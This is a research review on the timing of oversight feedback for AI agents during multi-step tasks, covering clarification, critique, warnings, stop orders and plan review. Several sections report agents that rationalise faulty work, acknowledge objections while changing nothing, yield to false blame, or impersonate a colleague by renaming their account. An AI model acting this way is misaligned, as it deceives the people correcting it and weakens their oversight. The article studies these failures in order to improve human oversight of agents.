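# When oversight feedback should reach an AI agent during a multi-step task

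## Agent runs, and the points at which feedback can arrive

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results until it reports that it has finished. The tools may search a database, run a program, edit a file or send an email. A task can take anywhere from a few steps to hundreds, and a wrong assumption near the start of a long one can spoil much of the later work. People and monitoring programs can correct the agent before it settles on a plan, while it is working, or after it has submitted the result. Researchers study which of these times works best for each kind of correction.

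### How a run proceeds

The model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as the external system that determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call and when execution may stop. The model's context is the text it can see when it chooses its next action, so a correction can influence that choice only if it is in the context.

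Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the procedure for Codex, the coding agent of the company OpenAI. Before the user's request goes in, the harness writes several other things into the context:

- general instructions for the model
- a list of the tools, with a description and the parameters of each
- a message on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission
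- the user's own standing instructions, which the harness gathers from several files
- a note on the current folder and command shell

The request comes next. The model answers with either a tool call or a message to the user. If the model calls a tool, the harness executes the call, adds the call and its output to the end of the context, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final message without calling a tool. Codex also has a tool for writing and updating a plan. The plan becomes part of the context, so the model rereads it at every step.

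*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) describes the context before step $t$ as a growing list, $s_t$, which contains the general instructions, the task, and then every earlier action followed by its result. If a critique $c_t$ arrives at this point, the harness appends it to form $s_t \oplus c_t$ and removes nothing. Codex handles changes of settings in the same way. If the user changes the agent's permissions halfway through, the harness adds a new message and keeps the old one, because an unchanged beginning lets the system reuse earlier computation. A late correction therefore appears at the end of a context that still contains all the mistaken work.

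The exception is compaction, when the harness replaces a context that has grown too long with a shorter version. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks whether the context is too long after every tool result. After compaction, the context contains only as much of an early correction as the shorter version preserved.

A run also leaves behind more than its context. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of a run, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Feedback changes the context, but files, tables and sent emails stay as they are until the agent acts on them or someone restores an earlier state of the environment.

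### A quarterly report and three moments to correct it

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can illustrate all three moments. A user asks an agent for a quarterly report, and the agent spends 30 actions on a table of calendar quarters before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. To fill in the details, suppose that the company's fiscal year begins in February, so its first quarter runs from February to April, and that the whole job takes about 40 actions.

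If the fact arrives at action 2, the agent has opened the ledger and grouped nothing. It reads one more sentence and plans accordingly.

Feedback that arrives at action 30 is harder to act on. The transactions the agent fetched are still good, but the sums, growth rates and charts are wrong, and the agent has to work out which of its actions relied on the assumption. The harness also needs a suitable point to insert the message. Gulati and colleagues insert theirs as a user message at the next clean turn boundary, between one complete step and the next.

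After the agent's final message, control returns to the user. In Codex, a reply from the user starts a new turn, and the harness sends it with the whole history, including the agent's statement that the report is ready. Alternatively, the agent can make a fresh attempt with a critique of the failed one in its context, an approach *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) tests in robot control. The harness can also return to an earlier step of the finished run, insert a message and let the agent continue, as Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) do in *From Uncertainty to Action*. None of these methods can recall a report that the agent has already emailed to the board.

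### Four kinds of feedback

Studies often group everything that reaches an agent from outside into one category. In *HAS-Bench*, a benchmark for people and agents who share a task, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single category of "human input" obscures the purpose of each contribution. They distinguish clarification, which acts on the agent's input, from feedback on its output and control over its actions. A slightly finer division helps with questions of timing.

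| Kind | What it conveys | In the quarterly report |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Information missing from the instructions | "By quarters I mean fiscal quarters, starting in February." |
| Critique | What is wrong with work already done, with or without advice | "The first-quarter column adds up January to March. Regroup the transactions." |
| Warning | That the run is likely to fail, without an account of why | "This run will probably fail." |
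| Stop order | That the agent must halt | "Stop. Do not send the report." |

Real messages mix these. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compares a generic warning with a short explanation of the suspect action, and the explanation turns the warning into a critique. The monitor for coding agents in *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) can let an action pass, describe a problem and suggest a way out, or pause the agent and ask the user for missing information or authorization. The pause is a stop order followed by a clarification. A stop order can also add no information. In one case from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, a user asked the agent to update a README file, but it began running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

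The best moment probably differs for each kind of feedback. A clarification should become less useful as a larger share of the agent's actions so far depends on the missing fact, a share Gulati and colleagues call commitment. But asking too early can waste the user's time, since the agent might have found the fiscal calendar in the ledger by itself. Users also do not always know what they have left out. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants who sent an agent to buy toothpaste often mentioned a brand only after watching it act against their preference.

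A critique can only come after the agent has done some work, and each further step gives the critic more to judge and the agent more to undo. At action 3, there may be few signs on which to base a warning that the run will fail, but by action 38 the agent has little time left to find a fault that the warning does not name. A stop order mainly needs to arrive before the action it is meant to prevent. Halting the agent just before it emails the board protects the board as well as halting it 20 actions earlier would, but wastes those 20 actions. This reasoning is based on how each kind of feedback works, and experiments may well contradict it.

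### What the agent does with it

Repair means changing the work so that the fault named in the feedback is gone. In the quarterly report, this means regrouping the transactions and recalculating everything that depended on them. If the agent only relabels the columns "fiscal", it has acted on the feedback without repairing anything. *Opera* (2026), which attaches a critic (a separate model that advises the agent) to coding agents, measures acting and repairing separately. It counts how many of the critic's notes the agent follows with an edit or a test within three turns, and how many an audit eventually closes.

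An agent rationalizes when it keeps the faulty work and gives reasons for it, for example that calendar quarters are the usual convention and make comparison with other companies easier. An agent that ignores the feedback carries on as before, sometimes after politely acknowledging it. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study teams of models that solve mathematics problems. In one of their designs, the solver can acknowledge a reviewer's objection and still pass on the same answer. For each correct objection, they therefore check whether the solver neglected it, whether the next answer changed, and whether the change solved the problem.

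The fourth response is giving way to a critique that is wrong. Suppose the table already correctly shows fiscal quarters, and a colleague from another department complains that the totals should follow the calendar. An agent that rebuilds the table looks as cooperative as one that repairs a real fault, while an agent that rightly declines and explains why looks like one that is rationalizing. The experimenter cannot distinguish these cases by the wording of the reply, and so has to know whether the critique was correct. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) also distinguishes responses that engage with the content of the feedback, by revising or pushing back, from those that change or keep an answer without engaging.

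Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, avoid doubt about whether the critique is right by making it deliberately false. In every scored run, the agent first reaches a state they have verified as correct, then receives a message blaming its work for a later problem. They record whether the agent accepts the blame, whether it cites the evidence for its work before changing anything, and what happens when they replay a fixed set of events on the final state. In one task the events are 60 secure connections to a website, which succeed as long as the agent leaves the site's certificate in place. Scoring only the reply would misjudge an agent that accepts the blame but changes nothing, as well as one that neither accepts nor denies the blame but takes the website down.

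### Comparing runs with and without the feedback

If the agent corrects its table after action 30, the message may not be the reason. The agent might have found the fiscal calendar in a settings file it opened at action 33. To find out, researchers need to compare the run with the same run without the message.

Li and colleagues get close to this by replaying a recorded run. They repeat steps 1 to $t$, insert one message, let the agent work to the end, and calculate

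$$\Delta_m(\tau, t) = S(\tau^{m,t}) - S(\tau).$$

Here $S$ is the task score between 0 and 1, $\tau$ is the recorded run, and $\tau^{m,t}$ is the run with a message of type $m$ after step $t$. Repeating this for every step except the last gives a separate effect for each of those steps.

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second continuation from action 30 can end differently even if nobody sends feedback. Where the recorded run succeeded, $\Delta$ can only be zero or negative, and part of any loss may be due to chance. Running several new continuations both with and without feedback helps reduce the effect of chance. Polezhaev and colleagues describe a baseline of $M$ continuations without a critique, whose variance shrinks in proportion to $1/M$. They also try pairs of continuations that share the same random numbers, but the inserted critique makes one context longer,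 so the random numbers soon apply to different decisions.

Comparing runs in which the agent asked for help with runs in which it did not can mislead if the runs are not matched, because the agent chose when to ask. It may have asked mainly on certain tasks or in certain kinds of trouble. For this reason, Polezhaev and colleagues call their own comparison of this sort descriptive.

Receiving any message may also prompt the agent to take a second look, whatever the message contains. The no-feedback condition in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore sends the same acknowledgement after right and wrong answers. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) uses a neutral result to separate the effect of having a failed tool call on record from the effect of the error message. For the quarterly report, one copy of the run would get the fiscal correction at action 30, another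 would get only "please continue", and a third would get no message.

Feedback that arrives after the work is finished is simpler to assess, because the revised version can be compared with the first. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts each answer by whether it was right before the criticism and whether it is right afterwards. Final accuracy alone can hide these changes, since it stays the same if criticism corrects ten answers and spoils ten others. Comparisons of runs with and without feedback have the same problem, so some studies report both a recovery rate (runs that would have failed and now succeed) and a disruption rate (runs that would have succeeded and now fail).

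### Success rates and reference runs

The success rate is the share of runs that pass the task's test. Many studies report pass@3 instead, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, then

$$\text{pass@3} = 1 - (1 - q)^3,$$

so an agent that succeeds half the time scores 87.5%. Anthropic contrasts this with the probability that all three attempts succeed, which for an agent with a 75% success rate is about 42%; its pass@3 would be over 98%. The measure also squeezes differences near the top. A rise in the success rate from 70% to 80% moves pass@3 only from 97.3% to 99.2%. Someone who needs one report, once, should care more about the plain success rate.

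These numbers can be compared with two reference runs. In the oracle run, the agent has the complete instructions from the start, with "fiscal quarters" in the request. In the run without feedback, it has the incomplete instructions and must finish alone. Gulati and colleagues carry out both, along with five intermediate versions in which they supply the missing fact 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. They disable the agent's tool for asking questions, so it receives the fact only when they send it.

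Those percentages refer to the average length of the oracle runs for the same model and task. If the oracle runs average 40 actions, "30%" means action 12, however long a given run lasts. The difference in score between the two reference runs indicates how much the missing fact could help. If they score the same, the agent did no better with the fact than without it, and an experiment on that task is of little use for studying timing.

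## How the value of missing information falls as a run proceeds

Gulati and colleagues give a formula for how the value of a clarification declines during a run, and they test it experimentally. On short tool-use tasks, telling the agent what to produce helps a great deal after its first action and very little by the middle of the run. Their results for other kinds of information and for longer tasks are weaker, and some contradict the paper's abstract.

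### The commitment model

In decision theory, the value of a fact is how much it improves the choice that follows. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this to agents' questions. Their agent asks only if the expected gain in utility from acting after the answer, rather than now, exceeds the utility lost by interrupting the user. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that "quarters" means calendar quarters, and a correct report has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0. Acting now has an expected utility of 0.7 and acting on the answer has a utility of 1, so the question is worth 0.3. If interrupting the user loses 0.05, the agent should ask.

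Dong and colleagues' agent does all its asking before it commits to a final action, so a late question wastes no work. Gulati and colleagues add the effect of delay:

$$\text{VOI}_d(t) \le \text{VOI}_d(0)\,\bigl(1 - C_d(t)\bigr)$$

Here $\text{VOI}_d(t)$ is the value of learning fact $d$ at action $t$, and $C_d(t)$ is the commitment, the share of actions so far that depend on that fact. If learning the fact was worth 0.3 at the start and the commitment is 75%, learning it now is worth at most 0.075. At a commitment of 85%, it is worth at most 0.045, which is less than the value lost by interrupting, so the agent should no longer ask.

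The formula assumes that the agent cannot undo committed actions, which is true of sending an email to the board but usually not of building a table. By action 30 of the quarterly report, perhaps 18 actions have relied on calendar quarters, so under the formula the correction has at most 40% of its original value. But the agent still has the transactions, and if it can regroup them in a few more actions, the correction keeps its full value.

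Counting actions also gives each the same weight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to get a repository's address from a colleague, Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The failure came from the only two of its 98 actions that changed anything outside the agent.

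### Four kinds of missing information

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts missing information into four kinds, which Gulati and colleagues adopt. The last column gives what Gulati and colleagues predict.

| Kind | What the agent does not know | In the quarterly report | Expected growth of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce | A spreadsheet or a set of slides? | Fast from the start |
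| Context | Background knowledge, such as business terms | What does this company mean by a quarter? | Fast from the start |
| Input | Which data or files to use | Which of two ledgers? | Roughly even |
| Constraint | Rules, limits and methods | Should the figures be in thousands? | Often invisible until the work breaks the rule |

Goals and context shape nearly everything the agent does afterwards. An input matters only to the steps that use it, and the agent can often find the right source itself.

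Constraints are harder to predict. An agent can break a rule for many steps without any sign of trouble, and then has to make finished work fit the rule. In one of Gulati and colleagues' examples, the user mentions halfway through that a budget report should be in thousands. The agents sometimes introduce rounding errors when they rescale the figures they already have.

### The experiment

Pu and colleagues create incomplete tasks by deleting information from complete ones and running agents on the result. They call a deletion outcome-critical if every trial fails, divergent if some trials succeed but the outcomes vary, and benign if the agents reliably fill the gap themselves. Gulati and colleagues use 84 of these variants, of which 37 are outcome-critical, 28 divergent and 19 benign. They come from three benchmarks:

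- MCP-Atlas: 36 variants that require tools on real servers, with 6 to 20 actions each
- TheAgentCompany: 30 variants of office work in a simulated software company, with 6 to 49 actions
- SWE-Bench Pro: 18 variants of repairs to real software projects, with 1 to 121 actions

Three models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) attempt all the variants, and a fourth, DeepSeek V3.2, attempts only those from MCP-Atlas. Each model attempts each of its variants three times under each of the two reference conditions and at each of the five injection points, which range from 10% to 90% of the average oracle run. That makes 6,048 runs. The missing fact arrives as a casual message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

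The experimenters round the injection point down to a whole action, with a minimum of one, so "10%" on MCP-Atlas nearly always means after the first action. In a six-action task, "30%" also means after the first action.

### Results on short tool-use tasks

The clearest results come from MCP-Atlas. To compare goals with inputs, it helps to calculate how much of the gap between the two reference runs each clarification closes:

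$$R(t) = \frac{S(t) - S_{\text{never}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{never}}}$$

$S(t)$ is the pass@3 score when the fact arrives at point $t$. For a goal that arrives at 30%, this gives $(0.50 - 0.40)/(0.80 - 0.40) = 25\%$.

| When the fact arrives | Goal: pass@3 | Goal: gap closed | Input: pass@3 | Input: gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the request (oracle) | 0.80 | 100% | 0.57 | 100% |
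| 10% | 0.78 | 95% | 0.46 | 54% |
| 30% | 0.50 | 25% | 0.36 | 13% |
| 50% | 0.44 | 10% | 0.36 | 13% |
| 70% | 0.39 | −3% | 0.32 | −4% |
| 90% | 0.39 | −3% | 0.25 | −33% |
| Never | 0.40 | 0% | 0.33 | 0% |

The goal results fit the prediction. In one task, the user wants data for a spreadsheet but does not name a format, and the agents choose JSON, a format meant for programs. If they learn after the first action that the user wants CSV, they produce it straight away. If they learn this halfway through, two of the three models have to discard three to five actions. By the 90% point, all three have already finished in the wrong format.

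The input results are hard to reconcile with the prediction that inputs lose value more gradually than goals, because both lose about three quarters of their value between 10% and 30% of the run. Gulati and colleagues also write that input clarification closes most of the gap up to the middle of the run, but it closes 54% at the first injection point and only 13% at each of the next two.

Both curves also rest on few cases, each of which is one model on one task variant. There are 18 cases for goals, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 means 9 passes instead of 14. Even if five cases went from pass to fail and none went the other way, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. There are 28 cases for inputs, so the fall from 0.36 to 0.25 means 7 passes instead of 10.

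The table also covers only 74 of the 144 combinations of four models and 36 variants, because Gulati and colleagues left out cases in which at least one condition did not run to completion.

The timing of missing constraints shows no effect on MCP-Atlas, but the test could hardly have found one, because the agents score 0.12 both with the complete instructions and without the constraint. This result is therefore no evidence that the timing of constraints is unimportant. Pu and colleagues got very different results on the same benchmark. When their agents could ask the user about a missing constraint, pass@3 rose by 29 to 45 percentage points, and with complete instructions every model passed at least 87% of the tasks. The two teams may have graded the work differently. Pu and colleagues count a run as a pass if it meets 75% of the checkpoints, while Gulati and colleagues describe matching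 the tools' output. For missing context, MCP-Atlas has only five cases, too few to conclude much.

### Results on longer tasks

In SWE-Bench Pro, a late clarification is still useful.

| When the fact arrives | Goal | Constraint | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the request (oracle) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
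| 90% | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Clarifications given at 90% of the run still close about half of the gap for constraints, about two thirds for goals and about three fifths for inputs. One likely reason is that an agent can easily edit a source file again. Another is that the average oracle run for some tasks was a single action, so all five injection points coincide, which flattens the curves. Some runs with early clarifications even outperformed the oracle runs. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to chance, and perhaps to a separate message standing out more than the same words inside a long request.

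These figures contradict the abstract, where Gulati and colleagues say that delaying any kind of clarification past the middle of the run is worse than never asking. Their appendix contains 22 scores for facts that arrived at 70% or 90% of the run. Twelve are higher than the score without clarification, four are equal and six are lower, most of them by a few hundredths. The largest drop, for missing context on MCP-Atlas, is based on five cases, and the next largest is the fall in the input score to 0.25. In the body of the paper, they also write that "earlier is always better", an intuition they reject in the abstract. Someone who remembers a missing rule when a coding agent has nearly finished should probably still mention it.

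Results on TheAgentCompany show little about timing because these agents fail most of its tasks even with complete instructions. They pass 20% of the goal tasks, 29% of the input tasks and none of the constraint tasks. With goal clarification, they score between 0.08 and 0.12 at every injection point, compared with 0.12 without it. With input clarification, they score slightly higher than without it at every injection point, and highest at the halfway point.

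The appendix also lists more cases for the two longer benchmarks than expected. With three models, TheAgentCompany's 30 variants should give 90 cases and SWE-Bench Pro's 18 should give 54, but the appendix lists 130 and 88. Some variants lack two kinds of information, and the table probably counts these twice, although the paper says each case counts towards only one kind.

Gulati and colleagues argue that the effects of timing depend on the task, not the particular model, because results from different models correlate. They measure the correlation with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. It ranges from 0.78 to 0.87 on TheAgentCompany and from 0.34 to 0.67 across all the benchmarks. But the results would also correlate if the same tasks were hard for every model. The correlation is strongest on the benchmark where timing made the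 least difference, so task difficulty may explain much of it.

### Is there a point of no return?

At some point in a run, it might be too late for clarification to help. Gulati and colleagues look for the latest injection point at which clarification significantly improves the score, correcting for five comparisons. They find such a point only for outcome-critical goals and constraints, at 30% of the run. No injection point passes the test for outcome-critical inputs or context, or for any of the divergent and benign variants.

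Clarification may still help after the 30% point. With so few cases, a modest benefit at 50% could easily miss statistical significance. A benefit is also easiest to detect on outcome-critical tasks, since agents almost always fail them without the missing fact.

Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, look for the point of no return differently. They take failed runs on travel-planning tasks, keep the first $k$ steps, and let a model continue from there without feedback. The last $k$ from which the model still succeeds is the point where the error became locked in. Of 20 runs where they could find this point, the error locked in somewhere in the middle in 14, at the first step in four, and at the last step in two.

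The mistake often became visible only in the final plan. In 27 of 112 failed runs, a rule-based check found a value in the plan that conflicted with what the tools had returned. In all 27, the agent had retrieved the correct value earlier and wrote the wrong one only when it put the plan together.

The lock-in point is uncertain, because a single continuation came within one step of the majority result only 63% of the time. The lock-in point also marks where the agent can no longer recover by itself, but the run might still succeed if a person supplies the missing fact after that.

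### Wasted actions

An agent that receives a clarification late can also waste work, even if it eventually succeeds. Gulati and colleagues measure this "wasted compute" by counting the pre-injection actions whose effects do not appear in the oracle run.

| When the fact arrives | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.4% | 0.0% | 0.7 actions |
| 30% | 39.7% | 9.6% | 4.3 actions |
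| 50% | 49.2% | 13.7% | 5.0 actions |
| 70% | 52.6% | 17.6% | 8.3 actions |
| 90% | 52.9% | 21.7% | 10.4 actions |

The table gives wasted actions as a percentage of the actions taken so far, so the number of wasted actions grows faster than the percentages do. In a 40-action job at TheAgentCompany's rates, the agent wastes about one action if the missing fact arrives 30% of the way through and about eight if it arrives 90% of the way through.

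Gulati and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits. An agent that does not know which table holds the customer records may list all the tables first. The measure counts this step as waste because the oracle run doesn't include it, even though what the agent learns from the list partly makes up for the missing fact. Two runs with the same complete instructions may also take different routes, and the measure would count that difference as waste too.

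Wasted compute is the study's closest proxy for commitment, so it allows a rough check of the formula. On MCP-Atlas, 38% of the work before the first injection was wasted, so the formula would limit a clarification to 62% of its original value. Goal clarification closed 95% of the gap. At 70% of the run, the formula would allow it to close up to 47%, but it closed none. The comparison is loose because the waste figures combine all four kinds of information, but it suggests that the share of wasted actions is a poor guide to a clarification's remaining value. The agent can easily redo its work early in a run, but something besides the wasted actions seems to hold it back later.

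Part of the explanation may be that models hold on to their first reading of a request. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the same information in different orders, in short dialogues with no files or tables to undo. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 42.8% of tasks when the ambiguous request came first and the clarification later, and on 50.0% when the clarified version came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 45.7% and 55.4%. Traces of the old reading were strongest in coding tasks, where an early assumption can shape the structure of a whole program. In a small follow-up, telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request raised success from 17.5% to 27.5%. Lin and colleagues cannot rule out other effects of the order, but their results suggest that learning a fact late can hurt an agent's performance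 even when it has nothing to undo.

### When agents choose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on seven tasks from TheAgentCompany. In these sessions, the agents could ask questions, and a simulated user supplied the missing fact on request. The prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to ask for it.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question | Successful sessions |
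|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | not reported |

Nearly three quarters of the first questions came between 25% and 50% of the way through. Gulati and colleagues conclude that this is far too late for questions about goals. That would be true on MCP-Atlas, but these sessions used tasks from TheAgentCompany, where the forced clarifications about goals made no difference at any point. The percentages are also not quite comparable, because the timing of questions is measured against the length of the agent's own run, and the injection points against the average oracle run.

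Claude asked less often and later than GPT-5.2 but succeeded more often. The content of the questions may be part of the reason, though the models differ in many other ways. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but the label is odd because the model asked questions in only half of its sessions, even though every task was missing information.

How often a model asks questions depends heavily on the setup. On a larger set of tasks from the same benchmark, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 trials when the prompt described a supervisor waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. Pu and colleagues also used a language model to check the agents' questions for faults. It flagged the timing in at most 4% of the trials with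 questions, and the quality of the question in 45% to 97%, depending on the agent.

An agent also cannot ask about a gap it has not noticed. Each task in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains three to five planted gaps that come to light as the agent explores. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and run queries, but 11% when it had only the task description. The difference was smallest for contradictory instructions, which an agent can often spot in the text itself.

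The advice to ask everything at the start therefore has limits. The agent can open the ledger without committing to anything, and may learn that the company has two calendars by doing so. The best time to ask is probably after exploring like this and before the first action that depends on the answer. An agent that notices a gap may still not ask about it. Even with full access to the database, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39% of these tasks, compared with 91% when it had all the information from the start.

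### How small errors add up

The commitment model describes a single missing fact, but an agent can also make a new mistake at any step. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of getting $t$ steps right is $p^t$. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to $s$ is therefore

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps. A 40-step report would come out right 67% of the time at that accuracy, and 13% of the time at 95% accuracy per step.

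Real agents break both assumptions because their accuracy changes during a run and they sometimes correct their mistakes, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step falls from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recover after an error. Such runs go wrong faster than a constant error rate would predict. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline but reports that real runs tend either to go well or to derail completely.

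The damage from one error depends on whether the agent can reverse it. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) tests this in three simple games. In ListWorld, the agent must delete list items from left to right, and a single wrong deletion ruins the run. In TreeWorld, it searches a tree of hidden nodes and can go back. In GridWorld, it crosses a board where stepping into a hole forces it to make extra moves. Even where agents almost never finish a game, they choose an optimal action in more than 60% of steps.

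Rakhsha and colleagues then give the agents perfect help at every step, either as a hint about the next move, a summary of the current state, or that summary in place of the whole history. The hints are about equally useful to small and large models. Replacing the history helps the smaller models but can hurt the larger ones. A shorter history helps most in ListWorld, and a summary of the state helps most in TreeWorld, where the agent has to remember which branches it has already searched. Because the help comes at every step, the experiment does not identify the best moment for a single message. But in ListWorld a correction has to arrive before the first wrong deletion, while in TreeWorld it can still save a run after the agent has taken a wrong branch.

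In practice, people often notice an error long after it happens. Wang and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of the failure in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The fault typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only about one in eight of those runs. Restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

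## Feedback before the plan is fixed

Many agents have a plan mode that lets the user correct the plan before the agent changes anything. In the experiments so far, answering the agent's questions at this stage usually helps. Editing the plan has mixed results, since it can fix a bad plan but also make a good one worse.

### From request to approved plan

In plan mode, the agent can look around but not change anything. According to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, for example, the company's agent can read files, search documentation and ask questions in this mode, but cannot modify files. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, describe a plan mode they built for the spreadsheet program Excel:

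1. The agent reads the workbook and the conversation so far.
2. If the request is ambiguous, the agent asks questions. The user can skip any of them, and the agent then makes an assumption and states it in the plan.
3. The agent writes a plan of at most seven steps, with one sentence for each.
4. The user edits the steps directly or asks for changes in the chat.
5. The user presses a button to execute the whole plan or only its first few steps. A separate agent, which has the tools for editing the workbook, then takes over.

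Plans for coding agents tend to contain more technical detail. A sample plan from Anthropic lists the files that will change, the order of work, the risks, and the tests that will show the work is done. In plan mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, cannot edit files until the engineer accepts the plan. In Manual mode, it instead asks permission before most individual edits and commands, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

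### What a reader can and cannot see in a plan

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) has models check their own plans for errors such as a misunderstood goal, missing subtasks and steps in an impossible order. A person can check for the same errors. If the plan for the quarterly report includes "add up January to March", anyone who knows the company's fiscal calendar can see that the agent has misunderstood "quarter". They can also see that the plan has no step for the charts, or that it calculates growth rates before grouping the transactions.

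A false assumption is harder to spot if the plan does not state it. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review plans. One had received a plan that could not work because of a network restriction, which another team had documented deep in its wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". The agent could not find those constraints in the code, and a plan that ignores them can look as polished as a sound one.

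People also miss visible errors. Six of the ten practitioners skimmed plans, limited their reading time or let plans through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the code later. One said they had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" because the agent constantly asked for confirmation.

### Asking questions during planning, research or writing

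Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *IDRBench*, tested when clarification helps agents that search the web and write long reports. They started with 100 detailed requests, each paired with a finished report, and had a model cut 10% to 90% of the text from each request. The agent received the shortened request. If it asked a question, another model answered as the user, relying on the finished report for what the user wanted. The score averaged five measures of how closely the agent's report matched the finished one, so it does not measure whether the report is accurate.

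In the main experiment, seven models could each ask once during planning, up to three times during research and once before writing. Their average score was 6.39 points higher than in runs without questions. The gain ranged from 3.37 points for GPT-5.1 to 10.96 for Llama-4-Maverick.

Feng and colleagues studied timing on 30 of the 100 tasks by letting two of the models ask questions at only one stage.

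| When the agent could ask | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gain | Llama-4-Maverick | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.71 | – | 53.49 | – |
| Planning only (one turn) | 75.78 | 2.07 | 62.31 | 8.82 |
| Research only (three turns) | 75.27 | 1.56 | 57.69 | 4.20 |
| Writing only (one turn) | 74.26 | 0.55 | 55.18 | 1.69 |
| All three stages (five turns) | 78.39 | 4.68 | 63.23 | 9.74 |

Planning was the best single stage for feedback for both models. Unequal budgets don't explain this, because research got three turns and planning got only one. Planning led research by 4.62 points for Llama but by only 0.51 for Gemini, which could easily be chance with 30 tasks. The order fits the results from short tool-use tasks, where information about the goal lost value steeply early on. Questions asked just before writing still helped a little, however.

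The later stages account for a larger share of Gemini's gain than of Llama's. Llama got about nine tenths of its full gain from the planning question alone, while Gemini got less than half. Some of Gemini's useful questions may have depended on what it read in the sources. Being able to ask at every stage also gave it more turns, so the extra gain may come from the number of questions as well as their timing.

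Questions did not always help. Across all seven models and 100 tasks, the score rose in 74.4% of cases, changed by no more than half a point in 5.7%, and fell in 19.9%. It fell on 31 of the 100 tasks for Qwen3-235B and on six for Llama. Some of these drops were probably due to chance differences between runs rather than harm from the answers.

The simulated user may also be slightly too helpful. In a check on ten tasks with Gemini, answers from two real people raised the average score from 71.25 to 76.76, while the simulated user's answers raised it to 78.42.

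The spreadsheet study suggests that people give more information when answering an agent's questions than when reading its plan. Kumar and colleagues had 24 people complete two similar tasks, such as creating a budget and creating a schedule, one with plan mode and one without. In plan mode, participants stated an average of 4.1 requirements in answer to the agent's questions and 0.7 after reading the plan. Only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan, and two edited it directly.

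Plan mode led participants to give feedback earlier. They gave 14% of their requirements after the agent had begun editing the workbook, compared with 41% without plan mode. But the finished workbooks were similar. Sessions in plan mode took longer on average (10.4 minutes instead of 8.8), though the model generated about a third less text. The tasks were short and their results were easy to change, so early feedback had little time-consuming rework to prevent.

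### When people edit the plan

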